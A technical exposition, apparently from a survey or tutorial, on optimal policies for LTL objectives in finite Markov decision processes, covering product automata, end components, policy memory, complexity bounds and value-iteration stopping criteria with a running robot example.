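Distances help check results as well as build policies. To certify a lower bound, Chatterjee and colleagues require a claimed value x(s) and a distance to T for each state s. An action counts towards the distance only if the expected claimed value after it is at least x(s). Every state with a positive claimed value must be at finite distance from T. Suppose someone claims 0.9 at home and at A, 1 at B and 0 after a breakdown. These values solve the Bellman equations. But going to A gives an expected value of only 0.81 and going to B only 0.8, so waiting is the only action at home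 that counts. Since waiting gets the robot no closer to B, home has no finite distance and the claim fails.

### Minimising, and staying safe

Now let T be the set of bad states we want to avoid, and let U(s) be the infimum, over all policies, of the probability of reaching T from s. The Bellman equations for U have a minimum where those for V have a maximum. The minimising case is easier, because any policy that chooses a minimising action in each state is optimal.

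Let x be any non-negative solution of the equations with the minimum, and let π be a memoryless policy that picks a minimising action in every state, breaking ties arbitrarily. Then x also solves π's own equations. Since π's probabilities are the least solution of those equations, π reaches T from s with probability at most x(s). Hence U(s) ≤ x(s), so U is again the least non-negative solution. Taking x = U shows that π reaches T with probability at most U(s). No policy can make this probability lower than U(s), so π is optimal from every state. The same argument failed for the waiting policy because it gives only an upper bound on the probability of reaching T, but an upper bound is what the controller needs here.

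The robot's chance of breaking down is an example. Both A and B lead straight home, so the equation at home becomes

x(home) = min{x(home), 0.9 · x(home) + 0.1, 0.8 · x(home) + 0.2}

Every number from 0 to 1 solves it. The true minimum is 0, and waiting forever attains it because waiting avoids a breakdown, although it also prevents reaching B.

The linear program for computing U can give the wrong answer unless the states where U is 0 are found first and x is fixed at 0 there. The program maximises Σ x(s), with x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every action. For the robot, x = 1 in every state satisfies all these constraints, so the solution would wrongly imply that a breakdown is certain. Forejt and colleagues find the states where U is 0 with a search that ignores the exact probabilities. It starts from T and keeps adding every state in which all available actions have some chance of leading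 into the set collected so far. The states left out at the end have U = 0, because in each of them some action is sure to stay outside the set. For the robot, the search stops immediately with "broken down" alone, since waiting keeps it safe at home and from A and B it can only go home.

Once these states have the value 0, the equations for U have exactly one solution. In each remaining state outside T, every action has some chance of moving the process closer to T, so no policy can stall there. When maximising, setting the zero-value states to 0 does not ensure a unique solution, because the robot can still stall in home, which has positive value.

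Chatterjee and colleagues give a small example in which the minimum is strictly between 0 and 1. In state s, the controller can go straight to the bad state t, or take an action that leads to z, back to s, or to t, with probability 1/3 each. State z is a trap that the process never leaves. The second action is better, and it gives x(s) = (x(z) + x(s) + 1)/3, or x(s) = (1 + x(z))/2. If x(z) can take any value from 0 to 1, x(s) can take any value from 1/2 to 1. Fixing x(z) at 0 leaves only x(s) = 1/2.

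Everything said about minimising reachability carries over to maximising safety, because G ¬broken is the negation of F broken. The highest probability of staying safe forever is 1 − U(s), and the same memoryless deterministic policy attains it. Writing y = 1 − x turns the equations for U into

y(s) = 0 if s is bad

y(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · y(s′) if s is not bad

Outside the bad states, this is the same equation as for maximising reachability, but the safety values are its greatest solution between 0 and 1, while the reachability values are its least. For safety, therefore, minimising is the case that needs care. The lowest probability with which the robot, starting from home, can avoid B forever is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a policy that attains it must actually head for B.

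## Why does every LTL formula have an optimal policy on a finite model?

The robot's third task, F a ∧ F b ∧ GF home, is harder than reaching a target because the robot's best action at home depends on which places it has already visited, and the state "home" does not record that. Adding this record to the state turns the task into a reachability objective, for which an optimal policy always exists. The robot can follow that policy in the original model using finite memory. The same construction works for every finite MDP and every ω-regular objective, including every LTL formula, so some deterministic finite-memory policy always attains the optimal value.

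In *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (1990; journal version 1998), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis studied whether optimal policies exist in a more general setting and gave algorithms for constructing them. In this setting, there are finitely many events, each an ω-regular set, and every run earns a reward that depends on which events occur. A single formula is the special case with one event and a reward of 1 when it occurs. The proof for this case uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, as Forejt and colleagues do, and runs it alongside the MDP.

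### The product MDP

Let the automaton have states Q, initial state q₀, transition function δ and Rabin pairs (Nᵢ, Iᵢ), where Nᵢ is the set of states it may visit only finitely often.

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is the state of the automaton after it has read the labels of s and of the states visited before it. The product starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))) and has the same actions as the original. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), then in the product it leads from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) with the same probability. A run of the product is accepting if the automaton states along it satisfy the Rabin condition.

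An automaton with four states is enough for the robot's third task. The states "none", "A", "B" and "both" record which of A and B the robot has visited so far. The automaton accepts if it reads the label "home" infinitely often while in "both". This puts the acceptance condition on transitions instead of states, a variant that *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, also allows. With acceptance on states, the automaton would need a fifth state to separate "home just now" from "somewhere else just now". Either way, a run of the product is accepting if it visits (home, both) infinitely often.

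The product has 4 · 4 = 16 states, and the robot can reach 12 of them. For example, it can never be in (at A, none), because the automaton records the visit as soon as the robot arrives.

### Policies keep their values

Since the automaton is deterministic, each history of the original MDP determines the automaton states and so matches exactly one history of the product. Deleting the automaton states from a product history recovers the original history. Each policy on one model therefore corresponds to a policy on the other that chooses the same actions with the same probabilities after matching histories.

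The transition probabilities are also the same, so matching cylinders have the same probability. Cylinder probabilities determine the whole measure, so matching sets of runs have the same probability too. A run of the original model satisfies φ exactly when the matching run of the product is accepting. Every policy therefore has the same value on both models, so the two optimal values are equal and an optimal policy for one model is optimal for the other. Etessami attributes the one-to-one correspondence between histories to the automaton's determinism. With a nondeterministic automaton, several product histories could match one original history.

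The translation does change how much memory the policy uses. A memoryless policy on the product chooses its action based on s and q, so on the original MDP it is a finite-memory policy with q as its memory state.

### Where runs end up

The next step concerns the long run, and it holds for any finite MDP, product or not. An end component consists of a set T of states and, for each s in T, a non-empty set B(s) of actions available there, such that

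- no action in B(s) can lead out of T, for any s in T;
- every state in T can reach every other state in T using only these actions.

The robot's original model has two end components, "home" with the action "wait" and "broken down" with the action "stay". "Home" and A together do not form an end component, because the trip to A may end in a breakdown. Adding "broken down" to the set does not make it one either, because no path leads back from "broken down" to the other two states.

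By the limit theorem for end components, the states that a run visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in them form an end component with probability 1 under any policy.

To prove it, let T be the set of states that a run visits infinitely often and, for each s in T, let B(s) be the set of actions that the run takes infinitely often in s. T and every B(s) are nonempty because the MDP has finitely many states and actions.

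Suppose action a leads from s to s′ with probability p > 0, whatever happened before. Then the probability that the controller takes a in s another k times without any of them leading to s′ is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. So for each n, there is probability 0 that a run takes a in s infinitely often but a never leads from s to s′ after step n. Since there are countably many values of n and finitely many choices of s, a and s′, the probability that this happens for at least one combination is also 0. Therefore, with probability 1, every state that an action in B(s) can lead to is in T.

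T is also connected. The run uses each state outside T, and each action outside the sets B(s), only finitely often, so after some step it uses none of them. It still visits every state in T infinitely often after that step, so that part of the run contains a path from any state of T to any other. This completes the proof. Chatterjee (2012) sketches the same argument by contradiction in lecture slides. If the set were not an end component, the process would have to stay in it despite infinitely many chances to leave.

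The policy may have unlimited memory and may randomise freely. But it chooses a before the outcome is drawn, so it cannot stop the process from eventually moving to s′ if it keeps choosing a in s forever.

### The optimal value as a reachability probability

An end component of the product is accepting if, for some i, at least one of its states has its automaton state in Iᵢ and none has its automaton state in Nᵢ. Let U be the set of product states that belong to some accepting end component.

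Whether a run is accepting depends only on the states it visits infinitely often. By the limit theorem, these are almost surely the states of an end component, and if the run is accepting, so is that end component. Every accepting run therefore visits U, apart from a set of runs with probability 0, so no policy can make the probability of acceptance higher than the maximum probability of reaching U.

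This upper bound is attainable if a policy that has reached U can then produce an accepting run with probability 1. Staying in an accepting end component doesn't guarantee this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) points out that an accepting end component may contain others that are not accepting. Suppose trips to A never fail and the task is GF a. Home and A, with all their actions, then form an accepting end component. But home with only the waiting action is a smaller end component inside it, and a robot that stays there never visits A.

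In an accepting end component that satisfies pair i, the policy therefore also has to keep returning to some state t whose automaton state is in Iᵢ. In every other state of the component, it chooses an action of the component that can lead one step closer to t. In t, it chooses any action of the component. The run then never leaves the component, so it avoids Nᵢ from then on. As in the proof for reaching a target, the probability of reaching t within some fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound. With probability 1, the run therefore visits t infinitely often and is accepting.

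Accepting end components may overlap, and their policies may choose different actions in a shared state. To resolve these conflicts, we number the components and let each state in U follow the policy of the lowest-numbered component that contains it. Since the policy for component j keeps the run inside component j, the number of the component whose policy is being followed can fall during a run but never rise. It therefore changes only finitely many times, after which the run follows the policy of a single component, which succeeds with probability 1.

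Outside U, let the controller follow a memoryless deterministic policy that maximises the probability of reaching U. The combined policy is memoryless and deterministic on the product. From every product state, it produces an accepting run with exactly the highest probability of reaching U, which was the upper bound. Hence

J*(φ) = max over π of Pr(π reaches U)

and the combined policy attains this value. If J*(φ) = 1, it satisfies φ almost surely, which is why almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for a single ω-regular objective on a finite MDP.

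The 1998 paper by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis uses a different automaton, but the policy has the same two phases. As Etessami describes it, the controller first maximises the probability of reaching a target set. When it reaches a state z in that set, it switches to a policy for z under which the automaton accepts with probability 1.

### Reading the policy back

The optimal policy on the original MDP uses the automaton's states as its memory states. It starts with memory δ(q₀, L(s₀)). When the process moves to s′, the memory changes from q to δ(q, L(s′)). In state s with memory q, the policy takes the action that the product policy takes in (s, q).

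Forejt and colleagues give the same translation, but take the actions from any memoryless policy that maximises the probability of reaching U. That isn't quite sufficient, because such a policy can take any action after reaching U. The robot could reach (home, both) with the highest possible probability and then keep travelling until it broke down. The actions inside U have to come from the policy that stays there and cycles.

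The product policy is optimal from every product state, and every history leads to some product state, so the translated policy is optimal after every history, including those it would never produce. It therefore also meets the stricter definition of optimality that So and colleagues use for safety filters.

### The robot's third task

The reachable part of the product has eight end components. In four of them, one for each state of the automaton, the robot waits at home. In the other four, it stays broken down. No end component contains a trip to A or B, because each trip may break the robot permanently.

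Only one of the eight is accepting: waiting at home with both visits done. A robot that waits with a visit missing never completes F a ∧ F b, and a broken robot never comes home again. So U contains the single state (home, both), and the task becomes to reach it. The optimal values at home are:

| Visits done | Best action at home | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| both | wait | 1 |
| B | go to A | 0.9 |
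| A | go to B | 0.8 |
| none | go to A or go to B | 0.72 |

If A is done, the trip to B succeeds with probability 0.8, while another trip to A would lower the value to 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. If neither is done, starting with A gives 0.9 · 0.8 and starting with B gives 0.8 · 0.9, so the order doesn't matter and the optimal value is 0.72.

If the robot starts with A, the resulting policy is "go to A, then to B, then wait". It uses only three of the four memory states, since it never visits B first. A deterministic policy that attains 0.72 needs at least three memory states, because it has to take three different actions at home. Without memory the value is 0, even with randomisation.

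Without GF home, the task is F a ∧ F b. The same four automaton states work, and the automaton accepts once it reaches "both". The robot may break down after it has finished both visits, so being broken down with both visits done is now a second accepting end component. The optimal value is still 0.72.

Among memoryless policies, the deterministic ones still have value 0, but randomised ones do better. Suppose that the robot chooses A for each trip with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Let x be the probability that it still reaches B once it has visited A and come home. Then

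x = 0.9p · x + 0.8(1 − p), so x = 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

The corresponding probability y of reaching A after a visit to B is 0.9p / (1 − 0.8(1 − p)). The value of the policy is

0.9p · x + 0.8(1 − p) · y

which is largest at p ≈ 0.56, where it is about 0.631. The remaining gap to 0.72 comes from wasted trips. After visiting A, the robot still picks A more than half the time, and each of these trips has a 10% chance of breaking it.

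### How much memory an optimal policy needs

With a Rabin automaton, an optimal policy has to remember at most the automaton's state, and sometimes it needs no memory at all. In one version of Forejt and colleagues' risky-or-safe system, the controller can reset the system after a failure, and the task is to finish eventually and to take the risky procedure at least once. The automaton for this task has three states, but the policy "always take the risky procedure, and reset after every failure" is memoryless and succeeds with probability 1.

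Memory can raise the highest achievable probability of satisfying a formula from 0 to 1, even when every transition is deterministic. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. From its usual place it can stay put or drive to the station, and from the station it comes straight back. A memoryless policy either never drives to the station or drives there with the same positive probability at every step, which almost surely leads to infinitely many visits. It therefore succeeds with probability 0 in both cases, while a policy that remembers whether the car has been to the station can succeed with certainty.

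Policies for parity automata need no extra memory either. A parity automaton assigns a whole number to each of its states and accepts if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even. This is a Rabin condition with one pair for each even number c, which requires c to occur infinitely often and every lower number only finitely often. Gimbert, in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that parity objectives on the states of any finite MDP have deterministic, memoryless optimal policies. For the Büchi condition, which requires visiting a given set of states infinitely often, Beauquier (2002) proved that a single memoryless policy is optimal from every state and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. According to *A Survey of Stochastic Omega-Regular Games*, optimal policies for parity objectives need neither memory nor randomisation even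 against an opponent, in stochastic games where the players take turns.

Like a Rabin condition, a Streett condition is a list of pairs. Hahn and colleagues describe each pair as a red and a green set of states. The automaton accepts if, for every pair, it visits the red set only finitely often or the green set infinitely often. A Rabin condition requires only one good pair, and a policy can satisfy it by returning to one state forever, whereas a Streett condition may require a policy to keep returning to several states.

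Suppose the robot's trips never fail and its task is GF a ∧ GF b. A Streett automaton for this task needs to record only the latest label, with one pair for A and one for B, so it is in the same state every time the robot is at home. The whole product is one accepting end component, but a memoryless deterministic policy makes the same trip every time and never goes to the other place. With one extra bit of memory to record which place is due next, the policy can alternate between them. A Rabin automaton for the same task must record this information in its own states, so the bit is already part of the product state.

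For Streett conditions in general, Hahn and colleagues say that a latest appearance record, which tracks the order in which things last occurred, is a suitable memory. Inside a single end component, a simpler scheme also works. The policy keeps a pointer to one of the component's states, heads for that state, and moves the pointer to the next state after arriving. The run then visits every state of the component infinitely often. In *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) make the same distinction between the two conditions for stochastic games, where parity objectives have memoryless optimal policies and Streett objectives may require memory.

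The distinction also matters for worst cases, where the policy minimises the formula's probability. Hahn and colleagues point out that minimising the probability of a Rabin condition is the same as maximising that of a Streett condition. So with a given Rabin automaton, a policy can maximise the formula's probability using only the automaton's state as memory, but may need more memory to minimise it.

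### Why randomisation never raises the optimum

The optimal policy built from the product is deterministic, and it does as well as any policy, including randomised ones. There is also a more direct reason why randomising can't help. A controller could make all its random choices before the process starts, by drawing one action for every possible history. It would then follow a deterministic policy drawn at random. The value of the randomised policy is the average of the values of these deterministic policies, so at least one of them is at least as good as the randomised policy.

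This is consistent with the memoryless robot's improvement from 0 to 0.631 by tossing a coin, because the deterministic policies that its coin tosses produce are not memoryless. One sends the robot to A and then to B, and another sends it to A three times before B. Randomisation lets a memoryless controller imitate policies with memory, some good and some wasteful. For GF a ∧ GF b, if trips never fail, a robot that tosses a coin at home visits both places infinitely often with probability 1, without the extra bit. In general, a policy that chooses at random among all the actions of an end component visits every state in it infinitely often. Randomisation can therefore replace the memory that a Streett condition requires inside an end component, but it can't replace the automaton's state, as the gap between 0.631 and 0.72 shows.

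### Rewards that depend on several events

The same proof covers the general question of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in which the reward depends on which of several ω-regular events occur. The product now includes one deterministic automaton for each event, and the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the limit theorem, a run almost surely settles in an end component, and that component determines the run's reward.

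For each product state, let r be the highest reward that an end component containing the state can give. Add an action "stop" that leads to a new target with probability r and to a dead end with probability 1 − r. The highest expected reward in the product is then the highest probability of reaching the new target, so an optimal policy exists. Where this policy chooses "stop", the controller of the original MDP instead stays in the best end component and keeps visiting all of its states, which requires only finite memory.

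Suppose that a run of the robot has reward 1 if the events F a, F b and GF home all occur, 0.85 if F a and GF home occur without F b, and 0 otherwise. When the robot is home and has visited only A, staying there is now worth 0.85, which is more than the expected reward of 0.8 for going on to B. The optimal policy is to go to A, come home and stay there, for an expected reward of 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765. If visiting only A had a reward below 0.8, going on to B would be better, and the optimal value would again be 0.72.

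## How is an optimal policy computed, and what does it cost?

The proof that every LTL formula has an optimal policy on a finite MDP also gives a procedure for computing one:

| Step | Result | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Translate the formula | an automaton | doubly exponential in the length of the formula |
| 2. Build the product MDP | one state per reachable pair of MDP state and automaton state | proportional to the size of the product |
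| 3. Find the accepting end components | the set U of states in them | polynomial in the size of the product |
| 4. Maximise the probability of reaching U | optimal values and a memoryless policy | polynomial in the size of the product |
| 5. Read the policy back | a finite-memory policy for the original MDP | proportional to the size of the product |

The total running time is polynomial in the MDP and doubly exponential in the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the same bound for the property language of PRISM, a widely used tool. Exponential growth in the formula is better than exponential growth in the model because programs tend to be large and specifications short, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995). The tools mcsta and Storm also perform these computations. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken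 by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract the policy from Storm as well as the value.

### Why the translation is expensive

A formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. Making this automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again. Safra's 1988 construction turns a Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(m log m) states.

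For some formulas, the doubly exponential blowup is unavoidable. Suppose a system emits blocks of n letters, each a or b, with # before every block. At some point it emits $ instead of #, followed by one last block. The objective is for the last block to repeat an earlier one. An LTL formula of length about n² can express this by comparing two blocks letter by letter. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which earlier block will be repeated and store only that one, which takes about 2ⁿ states. A deterministic automaton has to store the whole set of blocks seen so far. There are 2ⁿ possible blocks and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

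Most formulas that people write are much kinder. The automaton for the robot's third task has four states.

### Why the automaton must not guess the future

One could try to avoid the second exponential by keeping the nondeterministic automaton and letting the controller choose its transitions along with the ordinary actions. The computed value is then never too high, because the automaton has an accepting run only if the word satisfies the formula, but it can be too low. In the block example, the controller would have to commit to one earlier block before seeing the last one.

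The error can be as large as 1, the maximum. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that accepts every word over the letters a and b, but has to guess each letter before reading it. Suppose a wrong guess ends the run. Every word still has an accepting run, the one in which every guess is right. If a fair coin produces the letters, the word is in the language with probability 1, but the controller guesses the first n letters correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the product has value 0.

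An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the optimal value of the product equals the optimal value of the original objective. Deterministic automata have this property under any acceptance condition, including Rabin and parity. So do good-for-games automata, whose choices a controller can always resolve from the past alone, even against an opponent.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are the most common nondeterministic choice. Such an automaton has an initial part, which may have several transitions for the same letter, and a deterministic final part. All accepting transitions are in the final part, and no transition leads back to the initial part. For FG home, the initial part is a single state that loops on every letter. At any time the automaton may jump to a state in the final part that has an accepting loop on "home" and rejects at any other letter. No deterministic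 Büchi automaton recognizes FG home, for the same reason as with FG¬b. The jump is a guess that the robot will stay home from then on, and the robot can make this guess correct by waiting.

However, some limit-deterministic automata give a product with the wrong value. Suppose an automaton guesses the first letter of the word and accepts everything afterwards if the guess was right. It is limit-deterministic and accepts every word, but if a fair coin picks the first letter, the product has value 1/2 instead of 1. The usual translations from LTL meet extra conditions that rule this out.

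Hahn and colleagues also give a simple translation from a deterministic Rabin automaton with k pairs to a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*. The Büchi automaton consists of k + 1 copies of the Rabin automaton. Copy 0 only keeps track of the state. At any time the controller may jump permanently from copy 0 to some copy i, where visiting Nᵢ ends the run and visiting Iᵢ counts as accepting. Making the jump permanent does not lower the probability of acceptance that the controller can achieve, because the controller can wait until it has reached an accepting end component and then jump to the copy for the pair that the component satisfies.

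The class is wider than these examples. Hahn and colleagues (2019) prove that an automaton is good for MDPs if it accepts the same words as a good-for-MDPs automaton and can simulate that automaton step by step without lookahead. This lets tools shrink automata with standard reduction methods.

Constructing a good-for-MDPs automaton from an LTL formula still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, according to *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025). Weinhuber and colleagues nevertheless call its practical advantage over a deterministic automaton "enormous" and report that all state-of-the-art systems use one. They present a reduction that removes further states, and a singly exponential construction for formulas GF φ where φ is a co-safety formula, meaning that whenever φ holds, some finite prefix already guarantees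 it. The patrol task GF(a ∧ F b), to visit A and later B again and again, has this form.

### Which formulas are cheaper

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that the double exponential is unavoidable for LTL in general. They show that deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1 under every policy is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, so no singly exponential algorithm can solve it. A formula fails this condition exactly when some policy gives its negation a positive probability, so deciding whether an optimal value is above 0 is just as hard. One of the exponentials comes from the controller's choices. In a model without choices, deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1 takes time exponential in the size of the formula and linear in the size of the model, and the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable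 with polynomial memory.

Restricting the formulas makes the problem easier, but how much easier depends on the question. *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* (Kini and Viswanathan, 2017) classifies formulas without U by the operators they use. Each entry in the table is a complexity class for which the problem is complete. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE stand for exponential time and exponential memory.

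| Operators | Can some policy reach probability θ? | Can some policy reach a probability above 0? |
|---|---|---|
| F, ∧ | PSPACE | NP |
| F, ∧, ∨ | EXPSPACE | NP |
| F, G, ∧, ∨ | 2EXPTIME | NP |
| F, X, ∧ | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| F, X, ∧, ∨ | EXPSPACE | EXPTIME |
| F, G, X, ∧, ∨ | 2EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

Every row also allows Boolean combinations of its formulas at the outermost level, so adding ∨ to a row matters only inside temporal operators.

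The hardness results in the middle column already hold for θ = 1. Deciding whether the optimal value is 1 can therefore take doubly exponential time even without X and U, and the difficulty isn't numerical. For the same formulas with F, G, ∧ and ∨, deciding whether the optimal value is above 0 is only NP-complete. Kini and Viswanathan translate such a formula into a union of exponentially many deterministic automata, each of polynomial size. The optimal value is above 0 if the controller can satisfy just one of these automata with positive probability. To reach a value of 1, the controller has to succeed with probability 1 after every possible random outcome, and different outcomes may require different automata.

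The first row covers the robot's task F a ∧ F b. With m places to visit instead of two, the automaton has 2ᵐ states, one for each set of places already visited. But this set can only grow, so a path through the product that never repeats a state passes through at most m + 1 different sets, and its length is at most m + 1 times the number of MDP states. Kini and Viswanathan give an algorithm whose memory use is polynomial in the length of the longest such path and only logarithmic in the size of the product, so it never has to store the exponentially large product.

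Tasks that finish can also be specified in LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but is interpreted over finite words instead of infinite ones. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) count a run as successful if some finite prefix satisfies the formula. They compare two methods. One adds a "terminate" action to the MDP and a proposition "alive" that holds until termination, and then uses ordinary LTL tools. The other directly builds a deterministic automaton on finite words, which reduces the task to reaching an accepting state in the product of the automaton and the MDP. The two methods have the same theoretical bound, but the direct one scaled better in their experiments.

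### Finding the end components

An MDP can have exponentially many end components. If a robot can move freely and reliably between n places, for example, every non-empty set of places is one. Fortunately, two end components that share a state combine into a larger one. The maximal end components, those that no larger one contains, are therefore disjoint, and there are at most as many of them as states. A simple algorithm finds them:

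1. Split the states into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which every state can reach every other.
2. Delete every action that can lead out of its own component.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left and every action that can lead to a deleted state, until there are no more of either.
4. If anything was deleted, start again with what is left.

In the robot's original model, the first split gives {home, A, B} and {broken down}. Both trips can lead from the first set to the second, so the algorithm deletes both actions. Home can then no longer reach A or B, so the second split puts every state in its own component. The algorithm deletes the two "return" actions and then A and B. Home with "wait" and "broken down" with "stay" remain, and these are the model's two end components.

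Each round takes time proportional to the size of the MDP, and each round except the last deletes something, so the total time is at most quadratic. For the product with a Büchi automaton, the algorithm runs only once, and U consists of the maximal end components that contain an accepting state or transition. For a Rabin automaton, it runs once for each pair. The run for pair i starts by deleting the states in Nᵢ and every action that might lead to them, then keeps the maximal end components that contain a state in Iᵢ. This misses no end component that satisfies pair i, because each one survives the deletion and lies inside one of the maximal ones.

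### Linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration

The remaining step is to maximise the probability of reaching U. The linear program from the reachability proof does this in polynomial time if the solver uses an interior-point method. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues know of no other polynomial-time approach (*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, 2026). The simplex method, which many solvers use instead, can take exponential time.

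Policy iteration starts with any memoryless deterministic policy, computes its probability of reaching the target from each state by solving linear equations, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. It repeats these steps until no switch improves the policy. Suppose the robot's task is F b and the initial policy is "always go to A". This policy never reaches B from home, so its value at home is 0. Going to B would succeed with probability 0.8, so the algorithm switches to that action. The new values are 0.8 at home and at A, and no action improves on them. Waiting now has the same value as going to B, and the algorithm has to keep the current action in a tie, or it could switch to a policy that waits forever. The algorithm terminates because each round improves the policy and there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, but the number of rounds can be exponential.

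Policy iteration is exact only if the software solves the linear equations exactly. Hartmanns and colleagues show that otherwise a tiny error can hide a large improvement. In their example, action a in the initial state reaches the target with probability 0.1. Action b usually returns the process to the initial state, but with a small probability δ it leads to either the target or a dead end, each equally likely. Always choosing b reaches the target with probability 0.5. But if the current policy is a, trying b once and then going back to a raises the probability by only 0.4δ, which is 0.0004 for δ = 0.001. A solver with an error of 0.001 can miss this improvement, and policy iteration then stops at 0.1.

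Value iteration is the simplest of the three methods and the one tools use most. After k rounds it has computed Vₖ, the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps. Each round needs only a few multiplications per transition. The values converge to V from below, but the number of rounds needed can again be exponential, and it's hard to know when to stop.

### When value iteration can stop

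For years, tools stopped value iteration when a round changed no value by more than some small number such as 10⁻⁶. Future rewards are not discounted here, so a small change does not guarantee a small error. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would, because every round would shrink the remaining error by at least 10%.

A chain of states that Haddad and Monmege published in 2014 shows how badly the test can fail. Two corridors, each n steps long, lead from a start state, one to the target and the other to a trap. The first step enters each corridor with probability 1/2. After that, each step moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. By symmetry, the process reaches the target with probability 1/2.

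In round k ≤ n, value iteration changes only the value of the state k steps from the target, raising it from 0 to 1/2ᵏ. For n = 20, the change in round 20 is 1/2²⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and reports a value of about 0.000001 at the start instead of 0.5. A run needs around 2ⁿ steps on average to reach the end of a corridor, and for n = 20 the estimate takes about 1.1 million rounds to reach even 0.25.

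Running value iteration for exponentially many rounds and then rounding gives the exact answer, but this takes far too long. A better method, interval iteration, also computes an upper bound. It runs value iteration twice, once from below and once starting with 1 in every state that can reach the target, and stops when the two results are within ε of each other.

For the robot's task F b, the upper sequence stays at 1 because "wait" makes 1 a solution of the Bellman equation at home. Collapsing the maximal end components before starting fixes this. Inside an end component, a policy can move from any state to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same optimal value. The algorithm replaces each component with a single state that keeps only the actions that might leave it. If no such actions exist and the component contains no target, its value is 0.

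For the robot, collapsing removes "wait" at home and sets the value after a breakdown to 0. What is left is

- x(home) = max{0.9 · x(A), 0.8}
- x(A) = x(home)

Starting from 1 in both states, the upper bound at home is now 0.9, 0.9, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.8 in successive rounds. The lower bound is 0.8 from the first round on, so the two meet after five rounds. In general, once the components have been collapsed, every policy reaches the target or a state of value 0 with probability 1. The Bellman equations then have only one solution, and both bounds converge to it. Under the corresponding policy for the original MDP, the controller goes to the state of the component where the chosen exit action is available and takes that action.

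Sound value iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced in 2018, computes an upper bound without a second sequence that starts at 1. For each state it computes x, the probability of having reached the target within k steps, and y, the probability that the outcome is still undecided. The true value is x plus y times some average of the values of the undecided states. Under a fixed policy, those values all lie between the smallest and the largest ratio x/(1 − y) among the undecided states. For example, the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start. After one step, x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, so the ratio is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is already the exact answer because there is only one undecided state, while ordinary value iteration has reached only 0.3. When there are several actions, the method needs extra checks to keep the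 bounds valid.

Optimistic value iteration guesses the upper bound. It runs ordinary value iteration until the old, unsafe stopping test is met, then raises all the non-trivial values slightly and applies the Bellman equations once more. If no value goes up, the guess is a correct upper bound, by the same induction that proved V to be the least solution. Otherwise the algorithm continues and tries a new guess later. For the robot, value iteration gives 0.8 at home and at A. Raising both to 0.81 and updating once gives 0.81 again, so 0.81 is a proven upper bound. On the corridors with n = 20, the check shows that value iteration stopped too early. If we add 10⁻⁶ to every value, the update raises the value two steps from the target, so the algorithm has to continue.

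Being safe doesn't make these methods fast. On long corridors, Hartmanns and colleagues find that they still give correct results but take excessively long.

### How the methods compare in practice

The same paper also includes a harder version of the corridors, with an added action that jumps straight to the end and is equally likely to land in the target or the trap. The best policy walks unless it is one step from the trap, where it jumps. It reaches the target with probability 2/3, and the worst policy does so with probability 1/3. For n = 20, ordinary value iteration in both Storm and mcsta gives 0.500 and 0.247 instead. Linear programming also becomes inaccurate as n grows. Of the nine floating-point solvers tested, the weakest were off by more than 0.01 as soon as n exceeded 18, and the best stayed within 0.01 up to n = 34. A stricter numerical tolerance doesn't prevent these errors,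 but they start at a larger n. Gurobi, a commercial solver, is correct up to n = 18 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and up to n = 28 with 10⁻⁹. Storm's exact arithmetic gives the right answer but takes longer.

These are artificial models, so Hartmanns and colleagues also ran a large benchmark. They first narrowed several hundred instances to the 144 on which at least one algorithm needed more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120 seconds. They then selected 80 that were structurally diverse: 50 from a standard collection of case studies, 18 grid worlds and 12 other models with non-trivial end components. The task is to optimise the probability of reaching a target in 35 of them and an expected total reward in the other 45. Each run had 15 minutes, 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and a result counted as wrong if its relative error exceeded 0.001.

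| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| value iteration with the unsafe test (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| value iteration with the unsafe test (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
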